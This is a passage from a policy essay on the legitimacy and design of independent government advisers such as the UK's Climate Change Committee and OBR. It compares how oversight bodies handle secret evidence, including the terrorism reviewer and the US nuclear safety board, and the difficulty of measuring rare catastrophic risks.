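The left has a similar complaint about the OBR. *Safety in numbers*, a paper from the Future Governance Forum, a progressive think tank, argued that the costs of public spending are easier to measure than the benefits, especially in the short term. When George Osborne cut Sure Start, a network of centres for young children and their families, the OBR scored the cut as a saving and did not estimate the long-term harm to children's health and education. By law, the OBR cannot comment on a policy's merits, but its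 choice of what to count can still make one policy look better than another.

These criticisms are largely correct, but they apply just as much to government departments, which make the same judgements less publicly. Hewson suggested that merging the CCC into its sponsor department might make its calculations more open to outside experts, but her own paper gives good reason to doubt this. The Treasury withheld its net zero calculations for two years, until the Information Commissioner ordered their release. A better remedy is to make an adviser publish its model alongside its advice and show how the answer changes under other reasonable assumptions.

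Ministers blur the distinction too. Katie White called the Seventh Carbon Budget "a science-led budget" when she introduced it, in a speech reproduced by Westminster Brief. Scientists can estimate how much warming a given amount of emissions will cause, but they have no special authority on how much of the cost this generation should bear. White also told MPs that the government had compared the effects of different pathways on growth, national security and public health. That was a better defence of the budget, because weighing those effects is a minister's job.

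### Choices that voters did not get

Hewson also thought the Climate Change Act had gone too far in "taking climate policy out of electoral politics". All the main parties supported net zero at the 2019 election, so a voter who thought it too expensive had no large party to vote for. Theresa May's government had adopted the target a few months earlier through secondary legislation. Hewson said there was no parliamentary debate, although an Institute for Government report she quotes elsewhere says there was "little".

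The parties are more to blame for this than the CCC, which could not make them agree. As ECIU points out in its defence of the system, ministers decide the level of each carbon budget and Parliament can reject it. MPs made little use of that power, and ministers offered them half a day to debate the Seventh Carbon Budget (Cooper, 2026, *UK Government Grants MPs Greater Say Over Net Zero Carbon Budget*).

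The OBR attracts a stronger version of the complaint, that it prevents governments from doing what voters elected them to do. The Future Governance Forum says Liz Truss saw the OBR as an over-cautious enforcer of orthodoxy. In a February 2023 essay for the *Sunday Telegraph*, Truss blamed her failure partly on "a very powerful economic establishment". Left-wing critics want higher public investment rather than tax cuts, but some of them also fear that this establishment would block their plans. *Ending Treasury-Induced Decline* (2026), by the campaign group the 99% Organisation, argues that governments have ceded control of key economic levers to institutions that "could strangle a radical progressive initiative", and includes an appendix titled "The Failure of the OBR".

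Dan Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, described how this might happen even if the OBR is unbiased. The fiscal rules depend on a five-year forecast, and the gap between that forecast and the limit is bound to fluctuate randomly. Every six months the chancellor therefore finds either a "war chest" or a "black hole". Cutting running costs and dismissing staff are difficult, so chancellors tend to adjust investment instead, and stopping and restarting building projects is wasteful.

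The Treasury Committee, which blamed chancellors' thin margins rather than the OBR, added that people often call for reform because they want more spending. That may be true of some critics, but it does not answer Davies's argument, which would also apply to a chancellor who wanted to spend less.

Both sides are describing the same arrangement. The OBR's forecasts constrain a chancellor only when the chancellor has adopted a fiscal rule and plans to meet it by a small margin, and chancellors have changed the rules repeatedly. Rachel Reeves did so in 2024, and the OBR did not stop her. According to the Future Governance Forum, the change allowed an additional £100 billion of capital spending over five years. Davies also claims that fiscal policy has produced much worse results since 2010, but the period includes a pandemic and an energy crisis, so the OBR's part in this is hard to establish.

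### From adviser to campaigner

In a 2010 framework document, the CCC and its sponsors agreed on a general presumption that its advice would not include detailed policy proposals unless a government asked for them. When Hewson made a freedom of information request for examples of governments asking, the CCC could name only four from the previous three years. Yet its 2020 progress report alone contained more than 200 policy recommendations. The CCC had also set itself the aim of countering misinformation, used "climate emergency" as a heading on its website, and urged ministers to set a timetable for restoring the overseas aid budget.

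The CCC replied that it cannot judge whether the government will meet a carbon budget without considering the policies meant to meet it. This is convincing, since the Act requires the CCC to report on what further progress is needed. But the argument does not justify comments on the size of the aid budget, which is at most indirectly connected to the UK's emissions.

Hewson was also concerned about members' outside interests. Rebecca Heaton left the CCC in 2021 after allegations of a conflict of interest with her job at Drax, an energy company that stood to gain from a technology the CCC considered necessary. Heaton and the CCC said she had taken no part in work directly involving Drax. An adviser on pandemics would face the same difficulty, because many leading vaccine experts work with vaccine manufacturers.

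Hewson wanted the CCC to withdraw from public argument, but some MPs want experts to speak up more. The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Zero sum game* (2026) complained that the UK's national academies, which represent leading scientists and scholars, fail to engage with public debate about energy. The MPs had heard that people trust scientists more than they trust the government. Keeping the CCC out of public argument would also remove most of its influence.

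A workable limit would let an adviser comment publicly only on whether a policy is consistent with a goal that Parliament has set. That would allow the CCC's letter to the transport secretary about electric cars, because the government's own plan relied on electric cars to meet its carbon budgets, but it would rule out the remark about overseas aid.

### Ministers who hide behind the advice

Politicians can use an adviser to avoid defending a decision as their own. Hewson argued that the CCC "excuses politicians from seeking democratic legitimacy for climate policies". The Future Governance Forum, writing from the left, made almost the same point about the Treasury. It argued that ministers who present spending choices as the work of outside forces suggest that the government is not in control. It quoted the economist Leah Downey, who thinks politicians hand over power partly because they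 are "frightened of the responsibility".

In 2025 the OBR calculated that planned welfare cuts would save £1.6 billion less than ministers had expected, and Reeves made further cuts to fill the gap. Many Labour MPs accepted the need for some reform, but objected that a forecast seemed to be determining how much support disabled people would receive. Their rebellion that summer forced ministers to retreat, and showed that elected members could still refuse to act on the OBR's figures.

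The Climate Change Act's comply-or-explain duty makes it easier for ministers to hide behind their adviser, because they have to give reasons only if they set a carbon budget different from the one the Climate Change Committee (CCC) recommends. The easiest course is therefore to accept the recommended budget and cite the CCC. An Act creating a new adviser could require ministers to give reasons whether they accept or reject its advice, including what the decision will cost and who will pay. This would take officials more time, but ministers would have to present an accepted recommendation as their own decision.

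### Paul Tucker's test

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for handing power to an independent agency in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). He was writing about bodies that make binding decisions, such as central banks and regulators, so an adviser that fails one of his conditions may still be legitimate. But the conditions help identify where its legitimacy is at risk.

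| Tucker's condition, in brief | OBR | CCC | Extreme-risk adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament can state the goal clearly | Largely met | Met: net zero by 2050 | Not yet met |
| Society's preferences are reasonably stable | Largely met | Weaker than in 2008 | Probably met between crises |
| Politicians struggle to keep long-term commitments | Met | Met | Met |
| Experts outside the body can judge its work | Met | Met if it publishes its models | Partly met |
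| The body makes no big choices about values or who gains and loses | Largely met | Not met if it had power to decide | Not met if it had power to decide |
| Parliament can oversee the body | Met | Met | Depends on access to secrets |

The fifth condition causes the most trouble. Hewson relied on a similar test from the political scientist Giandomenico Majone, who argued in 1996 that independent experts may pursue the welfare of society as a whole, but only elected politicians may take from one group to give to another. Climate policy affects energy bills, jobs and the division of costs between generations. Pandemic planning raises similar questions, such as whether to protect care homes or schools first when money is short.

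The CCC does not have the power to set carbon budgets, and on either test it should not. Hewson accepted this, but argued that the safeguard becomes worthless if everyone expects ministers to adopt the advice without examining it. That concern is reasonable for the budgets, since ministers have generally followed the CCC's figures, but it is much weaker for the policies needed to meet them, where ministers have rejected or sidestepped most of the CCC's advice.

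Downey proposes that legislatures regularly review the terms on which they delegate power. Parliament could, for example, reconsider an adviser's duties every ten years. A review would remind both MPs and the adviser that the adviser works for elected politicians, and would let MPs narrow a remit that had grown too wide. It would also give a hostile government an opportunity to weaken the adviser, so the existing duties would need to continue unless Parliament voted to change them.

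### The end of the climate consensus

Only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal it if her party won a majority at the next election (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). Repeal would remove both the carbon budgets and the CCC's legal basis.

Some Conservatives changed their position abruptly. In a November 2025 debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, an MP read out a passage from Conservative frontbencher Andrew Bowie's website that expressed pride in the UK's "landmark" Act. Bowie confirmed that he now wanted to scrap it because the cost to the British people was "far too high".

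UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists Bowie as due to propose repealing the Climate Change Act 2008 on 2 September 2026, under a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short speech in the Commons for a bill. MPs do not appear to have voted on the motion. TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)* has no entry for it that day, and UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (2026) lists the bill as a presentation bill, which an MP can introduce without a debate. Such bills very rarely become law without government support.

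Reform UK promised at the 2024 election to scrap net zero. According to TheyWorkForYou, six of its eight MPs and 85 of the 117 Conservatives voted against the Seventh Carbon Budget in June 2026. The two parties held fewer than a fifth of the seats in the Commons, so the Climate Change Act is probably safe until the next election. Its survival after that depends on the result, so voters now have the choice Hewson said they lacked.

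On 17 September the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee concluded that the political consensus on climate change "has broken down". It attributed this to a gas price shock and the rising cost of living, which it said had led people to scapegoat clean energy rather than blame dependence on fossil fuels. It also recommended dropping "net zero" from the energy department's name because the term had become a focus for opposition.

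The parties may be more divided than the public. The committee cited a YouGov poll from November 2025 in which 60% of respondents supported the net zero commitment and about a quarter opposed it. Three-quarters of those opposed expected it to leave them worse off.

Supporters of the Act sometimes make the dispute harder to resolve by treating scientific and political consensus as the same thing. In a motion published by UK Parliament, MPs condemned the Conservatives for planning to "upend the scientific and political consensus". But a party can accept that emissions warm the planet and still think the Act is a bad response. If its opponents ignore that distinction, voters may come to see the scientists as partisan too.

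### Do advisers cause polarisation?

Averchenkova and colleagues concluded that increased polarisation turned the CCC into a contested body. They studied parliamentary debates, which cannot rule out that the CCC also contributed to the polarisation, but the timing supports their conclusion. The CCC had advised on carbon budgets for more than a decade before the consensus collapsed, and the collapse followed a sharp rise in energy bills.

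Experience abroad suggests the same. The United States has no equivalent of the CCC, yet its parties are at least as divided over climate change. In Australia, the attempt to abolish the Climate Change Authority was part of an existing fight over the carbon price. In her own paper, Hewson criticised the CCC for giving too little attention to adaptation and wanted the government to consider doing more of it. This suggests she objected mainly to the costs of cutting emissions, and less to having experts study the climate.

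The CCC may still have contributed indirectly. While the main parties agreed to follow its advice on carbon budgets, they had little reason to argue in public about who would pay. That mattered less when most of the emissions cuts came from power stations, but about a third of the cuts still needed depend on households' choices, such as buying a heat pump or an electric car. Many people faced the costs of net zero before any politician had tried to persuade them. Hewson warned in 2021 that costly and disruptive policies need public support to last.

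### Would extreme risks stay out of party politics?

All British parties want to avoid pandemics, and voters do not yet associate spare laboratories or stocks of masks with the left or the right. Preparation also places few direct demands on households. If people turn against a policy mainly when they expect it to make them worse off, an extreme-risk adviser could avoid the CCC's difficulties for some time.

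Britain's experience during Covid-19 is a reason for caution. On 21 September 2020 the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers during a crisis, included a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown in a list of measures to consider immediately. Ministers chose milder restrictions. The minutes became public on 12 October, and the next day Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, called for a circuit breaker. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, resisted, then announced a second lockdown for England on 31 October.

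Publishing the advice ministers had received let the opposition challenge them with it, as supporters of publication would want. It also turned a scientific group's suggestion into one party's policy within a day. The governing party was also divided. In December 2021 nearly 100 Conservative MPs voted against their own government's plan for Covid passes, many because they objected to the restriction on personal freedom.

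Advice on preparation is less politically contentious than advice on restrictions. An adviser can report every year on laboratory capacity, long before anyone has to choose between closing schools and accepting more deaths. Parliament could protect the adviser by limiting it to preparation and leaving advice during an emergency to SAGE. The two roles would still overlap, because a pandemic plan has to assume something about whether schools will close, and many MPs have firm views on that after Covid-19.

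## Can an adviser work when the evidence is secret?

The CCC and the OBR influence ministers mainly by publishing what they find, and hardly any of it would help an enemy. But an adviser on extreme risks would sometimes find weaknesses that a terrorist or a hostile state could exploit. The UK government keeps parts of the National Security Risk Assessment secret and publishes a reduced version, the National Risk Register. An adviser would need to see the full assessment to check it, and would soon lose that access if it published everything it saw.

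### What has to stay secret

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. An adviser would take little risk by publishing a finding that the UK has too few laboratories, because the finding would not help a virus spread. But a list of the pathogens those laboratories cannot detect might help someone choose a weapon. A list of the substations whose loss would black out a city could also be dangerous, even if every entry came from a public document, so an adviser can't rely on the government's classification marks alone to decide what to publish.

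Removing the dangerous part of a document is difficult too. In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity asked two journals to omit the methods from papers on how bird flu could become transmissible between ferrets. Nobody found a workable way to pass the missing details to the researchers who needed them. The following March, after reading revised versions, the board backed full publication.

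Governments also hide information that is merely embarrassing. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning concluded in 2021 that the UK government "defaults to secrecy too readily", and that fear of criticism can be a reason. Local emergency planners, volunteer groups and businesses struggled to get the information they needed.

Ministers let that committee read the Official-Sensitive version of the risk assessment, which is restricted but not the most secret. The committee used it to check its conclusions, left its contents out of the report, and privately advised two successive ministers on how to amend the assessment. This worked for a single inquiry, but the public cannot tell what the committee advised or whether ministers listened.

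### One lawyer with access to the files

The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation examines secret evidence every year and reports in public. The University of Birmingham's *The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2018) traces the office to terms of reference that a minister, Lord Elton, gave Parliament in 1984. Section 36 of the Terrorism Act 2006 now requires the home secretary to appoint someone to review the main terrorism laws.

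David Anderson, who held the post from 2011 to 2017, thought it combined three ordinary ideas in a radical way: the government chooses someone independent, gives that person unrestricted access to classified documents and security staff, and promptly publishes the conclusions. In *Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* (2014), he wrote that he knew of only two governments that invited review on those terms.

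The reviewer's legal basis is thin. *To review or monitor terror laws*, an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, described the reviewer as having "no powers, no staff or premises" and working from chambers. The Home Office funds the part-time post, according to the trade publication IFSEC Global, although the reviewer mostly examines that department's powers. The explanatory notes to the *Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015* record that one person holds several statutory review posts at once, and the Act added more laws to the reviewer's remit.

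Section 36 gives the reviewer no right to see documents, so access depends on security clearance and the cooperation of ministers and the intelligence agencies. The home secretary must lay the report before Parliament and has no power under section 36 to cut passages, so the reviewer has to write a report that contains no secrets.

The government responds to the reviewer's reports by custom. Ministers have published responses, including several to Anderson's successor, Max Hill, but section 36 does not require a response or set a deadline for one. In law, ministers have a weaker duty to respond to the reviewer than to the CCC's annual progress report.

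### From a review to the Investigatory Powers Act

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked documents about mass surveillance by American and British agencies. The following year Parliament passed an emergency law on communications data that also required Anderson to review surveillance powers. The prime minister could remove passages from the published report on national security grounds but had to tell Parliament if he did.

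Anderson's report, *A Question of Trust* (June 2015), made 124 recommendations and called for a single, comprehensible law to replace a patchwork of older ones. Ministers published a draft bill in November 2015, and it became the Investigatory Powers Act a year later.

Anderson deserves only part of the credit. The emergency law was due to expire at the end of 2016, so ministers needed a replacement anyway, and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had also recommended a new Act. But the government already had a detailed public proposal when it started drafting.

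Ministers rejected one of Anderson's central recommendations, that judges rather than ministers should issue interception warrants. Theresa May, then home secretary, kept the decision with ministers because they answer to Parliament, but required a judicial commissioner to approve it as well. This "double lock" gave Anderson part of what he wanted. MPs could see exactly where ministers had departed from his advice because the recommendation was public.

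Anderson later checked for Parliament whether the agencies needed to collect data in bulk. Labour wanted an independent review, and most MPs could not see the evidence. In 2016 he and a small team with security clearance studied about 60 of the agencies' cases. They found that the operational case was proven for three of the four disputed powers and unproven for the fourth, large-scale hacking of devices. The report came out that August, after the bill had passed the Commons, so peers had his findings when they debated these powers, though they could not see the secret evidence.

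That arrangement depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement. A favourable report can act as the veil in the subtitle of Anderson's 2014 paper, "Searchlight or Veil?", by discouraging MPs from asking their own questions. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell if a reviewer had become too close to the agencies, because they cannot repeat the reviewer's work.

Jonathan Hall, who has held the post since 2019, has shown that a reviewer can still be critical. In 2023 he examined the police's use of a counter-terrorism power to question Ernest Moret, a French publisher, at St Pancras station. Hall concluded that the police had used the power for a public-order investigation, which Parliament never intended.

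His remit has since expanded to threats from foreign states. In May 2025 Hall recommended a power, similar to the one for banning terrorist groups, to act against state-backed bodies, and the home secretary, Yvette Cooper, promised to create it. His list of recent work includes a note on a National Security (State Threats) Bill in 2026. Ministers had good reason to welcome advice that gave them a new power, so their acceptance is weaker evidence of Hall's influence than it looks. The government has also commissioned him to review the offence of encouraging terrorism, according to *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer's website*.

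An extreme-risk adviser could be given the same access as the reviewer but would need a larger office. A barrister can judge alone whether a law is fair and whether the police have misused it, but judging whether a country could contain an engineered virus takes epidemiologists, laboratory scientists and logistics experts. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely.

### Australia's Monitor and the American privacy board

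Australia's equivalent has its own statute, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010. The Monitor can summon witnesses and demand documents, which the British reviewer cannot do. When a report would contain operationally sensitive information, the minister receives that information separately and Parliament gets a version without it.

These powers did not make ministers listen. Bret Walker, the first Monitor, complained in his 2014 final report that the government had not responded to his recommendations. That year Tony Abbott's government, which was also trying to abolish the Climate Change Authority, introduced a bill to abolish the Monitor. It dropped the plan when it decided to pass new terrorism laws.

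In the United States, Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the attacks of September 2001. Its founding law requires it to publish as much as it can and put classified material in an annex. In January 2014, after examining secret files, the board publicly reported that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records had no adequate legal basis. It could not identify any investigation of a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference. Congress ended that form of bulk collection the following year.

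On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed two of the board's Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They refused and lost their jobs within the week (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). Trump also removed the board's chair, which left one member and no quorum.

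LeBlanc and Felten sued. The founding law did not expressly protect members from dismissal, but Judge Reggie Walton ruled in May that Congress must have intended to protect them, because they could not otherwise do their job. According to Newsday, Walton wrote that any other ruling would shield the government's counterterrorism work from independent oversight. In July the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that the court later postponed the hearing until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission.

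The Supreme Court ruled for Trump and ended removal protections at independent agencies, according to Bureaucracy Times' blog post *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026). The privacy board's case was apparently still undecided on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to side with the former members. Felten could have stayed only until January 2026, so a victory would come too late to reinstate him.

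British law on dismissing advisers is different, but the political lesson still applies. When critics attack the CCC's members, its supporters can point to its published work, but fewer people can defend an adviser whose most important findings are secret.

### The nuclear safety board

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the closest existing match to an adviser on extreme risks. Congress created it in 1988 to advise the energy secretary on safety at the sites that make and maintain American nuclear weapons. The accidents it tries to prevent are rare and potentially catastrophic, and much of the evidence is secret. The board cannot give orders, but the energy secretary has to answer its formal recommendations under a procedure set out in the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023).

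| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Board sends the secretary a draft for comment | At least 30 days before the final version |
| Secretary accepts or rejects the recommendation in public | 45 days after publication, plus up to 45 more if the board agrees |
| Board reaffirms or revises a rejected recommendation | None specified |
| Secretary makes a final decision and publishes the reasons | 30 days after hearing from the board |
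| Secretary sends a plan for carrying out accepted advice | 90 days, plus 45 more if Congress receives an explanation |
| Secretary completes the plan | One year, or an explanation to Congress |

This is a stronger version of comply or explain than any of the UK's. The secretary must accept or reject each recommendation, in whole or in part, so a reply that only lists existing policies would not be enough. If the secretary refuses, the board can insist, and the secretary must then give reasons for refusing again. The secretary's duty also continues after accepting a recommendation, whereas UK ministers have no further duty at that point.

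If the board considers a threat imminent or severe, the president makes the decision and must give Congress the reasons. Classified information is exempt from publication, but the secretary's reports still go to the congressional committees.

The secretary can still reject the board's recommendations. In 2019 the board recommended better protection for workers at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. The board was concerned that a severe accident, such as a fire started by an earthquake, could expose people working nearby. The Department of Energy rejected the recommendation. The board later asked the department for an annual report on its own safety improvements at the site, but did not receive the one due in April 2026.

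### A legal right of access, refused

In 2018 the department issued an order that restricted what the board's staff could see. Congress intervened in December 2019, replacing the board's right to "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access" and allowing the energy secretary to refuse only people who lacked the right security clearance or did not need the information for their work. *Nuclear Safety* (2020), an audit by Congress's investigative arm, GAO, found that some of the order's restrictions had no basis in law. The department replaced the order in 2020 and signed an agreement with the board in 2022 (Exchange Monitor, *Deal makes clear DOE to fully cooperate with DNFSB fact finding*).

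In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the Department of Energy had refused none of its requests in the previous six months. A year later the board listed eight explicit refusals and called its problems with access the most significant in its history (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). It had been unable to review the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives from stray current at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads.

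A government can keep an adviser out without relying on secrecy. None of the eight refusals cited a missing security clearance. Officials said that meetings were for their own staff, that documents were "pre-decisional", or that the subject was outside the board's remit. They withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, saying the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

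The department set out its position in a March 2026 memo, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) attached to a letter of complaint the following month. In it, two senior officials, James McConnell and Greg Sosson, told site managers that the board was an advisory body, had no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves, and should not receive drafts of safety rules or other deliberative material. Managers who had doubts about a request were to withhold the information and refer the matter to more senior officials.

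Some of this is reasonable, since the law does exclude the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions, and officials may write less candidly if outsiders read their drafts. But the same law lets the board see whatever weapons information it needs for its work, and forbids it to publish deliberative material. An adviser can't prevent a bad safety rule if it sees it only after the rule takes effect.

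The board's allies have had little success. In September 2026 a bipartisan committee of New Mexico legislators unanimously approved letters to the energy secretary and the president about obstruction of the board and the loosening of safety rules, according to *New Mexico lawmakers warn of 'urgent threat' over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (nuclear-news, 2026). Two months later, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the nuclear site in Nevada.

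The law at least makes the dispute visible by requiring the board to give Congress a list of refused requests every six months. The list can be public even when the documents are not. The British terrorism reviewer has no legal right of access and no such list, yet Anderson described his access as unrestricted. While relations are good, cooperation seems to matter more than what the law says about access. Once relations break down, legislators can act on the list of refusals.

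### A five-seat board with one member

The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It had two members from January 2025, and Shetty (2025) reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that only Patricia Lee remained after Thomas Summers left in October. Lee was still the only member in July 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), and no later appointment has been found.

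The Spokesman-Review wrote that without a quorum for a year, the board would be able to offer "only nonbinding advice". The board's recommendations never bound the energy secretary, so the main loss is the secretary's duty to answer them. The 45-day deadline for an answer applies only to formal recommendations, which the board has probably been unable to issue since January 2026. Some officials have also treated the lack of a quorum as a reason not to answer the board's other requests, which the board disputes.

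Congress contributed to this by accident. The defence act that strengthened the board's access in 2019 also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes. A president can therefore suspend the strongest comply-or-explain duty described here by making no appointments, without repealing it. A British Act could avoid this by letting members serve until a successor takes office, and by making the publication of the adviser's findings, rather than a vote of its members, trigger ministers' duty to reply.

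### How a two-part report would work

An extreme-risk adviser could publish a report and send a classified annex to a parliamentary committee whose members are allowed to read it. If the adviser found a gap in the country's ability to detect a dangerous pathogen, for example, it could describe the details in the annex. The Lords committee wanted a new joint committee with access to the classified risk assessment, and that joint committee could also receive the annex.

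| | Public report | Classified annex |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Laboratories could not detect some serious threats quickly enough | Which pathogens, and which laboratories |
| Assessment | Plans are inadequate | Test results and intelligence behind that judgement |
| Recommendation | Close the gap by a stated date | Equipment and locations |
| Minister's reply | Accept or reject, with reasons that are safe to publish | The remaining reasons |
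| Next year's check | Done or not done | Evidence that the fix works |

The adviser would write the public part first and move a detail to the annex only if it could explain how publishing that detail might help someone cause harm. Embarrassment to a department would not be a reason to move it. The public report would list each annex item by number and date, so that readers knew something was missing and could follow it from year to year.

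Someone has to settle disagreements about what to remove before publication. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee shows the danger of leaving this to the prime minister, who can keep sensitive material out of its reports. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. An Act could give ministers a few weeks to object to particular passages and let a judge with security clearance rule on the objections. If ministers missed the deadline, the adviser could publish.

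Even with these rules, the annex would put much less pressure on ministers. Journalists could not quote it, and campaigners could not use it in court without closed hearings. An MP on the cleared committee who learned that a laboratory had failed its tests could question the health secretary in private, but could not tell colleagues or voters why the answer was unsatisfactory. A minister could also reject a recommendation in public and claim that the real reasons were in the annex.

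Secrecy would also make the adviser's own mistakes harder to find. A virologist outside government might have challenged an assumption like British planners' focus on influenza, but only after seeing it. The adviser could show its annex to a few cleared outside scientists each year, though people who depend on the government for clearance and research money may be slow to point out errors. It could also publish old annexes once the weaknesses in them had been fixed or no longer existed, so that outsiders could check its past judgements. But a weakness that ministers never fixed would stay secret indefinitely, so the cleared committee would need to be able to tell Parliament how many years each one had gone unfixed.

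## What can an adviser measure when there is no target?

Even an adviser with access to every secret file would need a standard for judging preparations. The CCC has emissions targets and the OBR has the fiscal rules. Both assess the government against these limits at least once a year. Because politicians have already accepted the limits, a minister who is off track cannot easily dismiss the gap as a matter of opinion.

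The statutory body that Baroness Hallett proposed after Covid-19 would not be able to compare pandemic risk with a target, as a climate adviser can with emissions. Nobody can observe this year's chance of a severe pandemic, and Parliament has never decided what chance it would accept.

### Twenty quiet years

An adviser cannot tell whether a policy works by waiting to see whether disasters become rarer. Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic is 1% a year, and a new policy halves it to 0.5%. The probability of 20 years passing without a severe pandemic is about 0.82 (0.99^20) without the policy and 0.90 (0.995^20) with it. So even though the policy succeeds, a government that did nothing would probably also go 20 years without a severe pandemic.

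The second probability is only about 1.1 times the first, so the quiet years are weak evidence that the policy halved the risk. Someone who initially thought the policy was equally likely to have halved the risk or done nothing should raise their probability that it halved the risk from 50% to between 52% and 53%. Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005.

| Years without a pandemic | Probability without the policy | Probability with the policy | Evidence that the risk has halved |
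|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 22% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 595 | 0.25% | 5.1% | 20 to 1 |

Reaching odds of 20 to 1, a fairly ordinary standard of proof, would take about 595 years. That figure is optimistic, because it assumes that everybody knows the original risk was exactly 1% and that nothing else changes the risk in that time.

A pandemic would not settle whether the policy works either. In any given year, a pandemic is twice as likely without the policy as with it, so if one occurred, it would only double the odds against the policy working, and the minister responsible could honestly call it bad luck.

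Researchers who study common dangers avoid a long wait for evidence by pooling data from many places. If 30 countries adopted the same policy and their risks were independent, they would accumulate 595 years of experience in about 20. That might work for dam failures, but a pandemic reaches almost every country at once, so 30 countries provide little more evidence than one.

### The CCC's other job

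The CCC also reports to Parliament every two years on adaptation to climate change. Adaptation has no target comparable to net zero, and its objectives are so vague that the High Court had little to measure when campaigners sued.

In *Progress in adapting to climate change* (2025), the Climate Change Committee listed 46 outcomes that a well-prepared country would achieve, such as buildings that do not overheat. It graded most of them twice, once for what had happened in practice and once for the government's policies and plans.

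| Grade | Delivery | Policies and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 3 |
| Partial | 6 | 15 |
| Limited | 19 | 18 |
| Insufficient | 12 | 9 |
| Unable to evaluate | 9 | 1 |

The CCC could grade the plans for 45 outcomes but delivery for only 37. It could grade a plan by reading it, but it needed data to judge delivery, and nine outcomes had too few indicators. One of these was overheating in buildings, although every hot summer provides a test. Almost none of the existing indicators had a target, so while the CCC called the UK's preparations "inadequate", it could rarely say by how much they fell short.

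The CCC could be blunter where there was a numerical target. It lowered its score for the performance of the water system because water companies were fixing leaks too slowly to meet their targets. But AtkinsRealis and Climate Sense's *Review of adaptation targets and indicators* (2026), which the CCC commissioned, found that robust targets were rare outside regulated sectors such as water and energy. Most indicators tracked actions or risks rather than progress towards an objective. Nobody can tell from a count of new flood barriers, for example, whether protection is keeping up with the rising danger.

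### Three years to get an objective

In its April 2025 report, the CCC asked ministers to set clear national objectives by the end of the year. Emma Hardy, the minister responsible, agreed in August that the approach needed strengthening, in her *Letter from Emma Hardy MP to Baroness Brown* (2025). In October the CCC advised that the objectives should prepare the country for at least 2°C of global warming by 2050. It also wanted measurable milestones every five years, according to Envirotec's *CCC calls on government to urgently raise ambition levels* (2025).

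UK ministers replied formally two weeks later. In the *Government response to the Climate Change Committee 2025 adaptation progress report* (2025), they promised measurable objectives, but only in the next National Adaptation Programme, due in 2028.

In May 2026 the CCC proposed 39 targets of its own in *A Well-Adapted UK*, according to Carbon Brief. Swenja Surminski, a member of the CCC's adaptation committee, explained the change of approach to MPs in the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). She said the risks had been clear for some time, but it was less clear "what a well-adapted UK actually looks like".

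Some of the proposed targets are much easier to check than others. The first three in this table come from Hello Rayo's *UK way of life at risk due to climate change* and the last two from Carbon Brief.

| Proposed target | How anyone could check it |
|---|---|
| No more heat deaths in 2050 than today | Estimates after each summer, adjusted for the weather |
| No more homes at risk of flooding than today | Flood maps and models |
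| Water supplies that can withstand a one-in-500-year drought by 2040 | Models only |
| Classrooms between 16°C and 25°C by 2050 | Thermometers |
| Emergency services equipped for all weather by 2030 | Inspection, once somebody defines "equipped" |

Heatwaves happen often enough for an adviser to measure the harm they do. More than 2,700 people are thought to have died from heat in England and Wales in May and June 2026 alone, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Response to the government's new climate adaptation package*. Droughts as severe as the one in the drought target, like pandemics, are too rare to measure this way. A water company that ignored the target completely would have a 96% chance of getting through 20 years without such a drought. The target is still useful because engineers can model how long a reservoir would last, but its value depends on the model.

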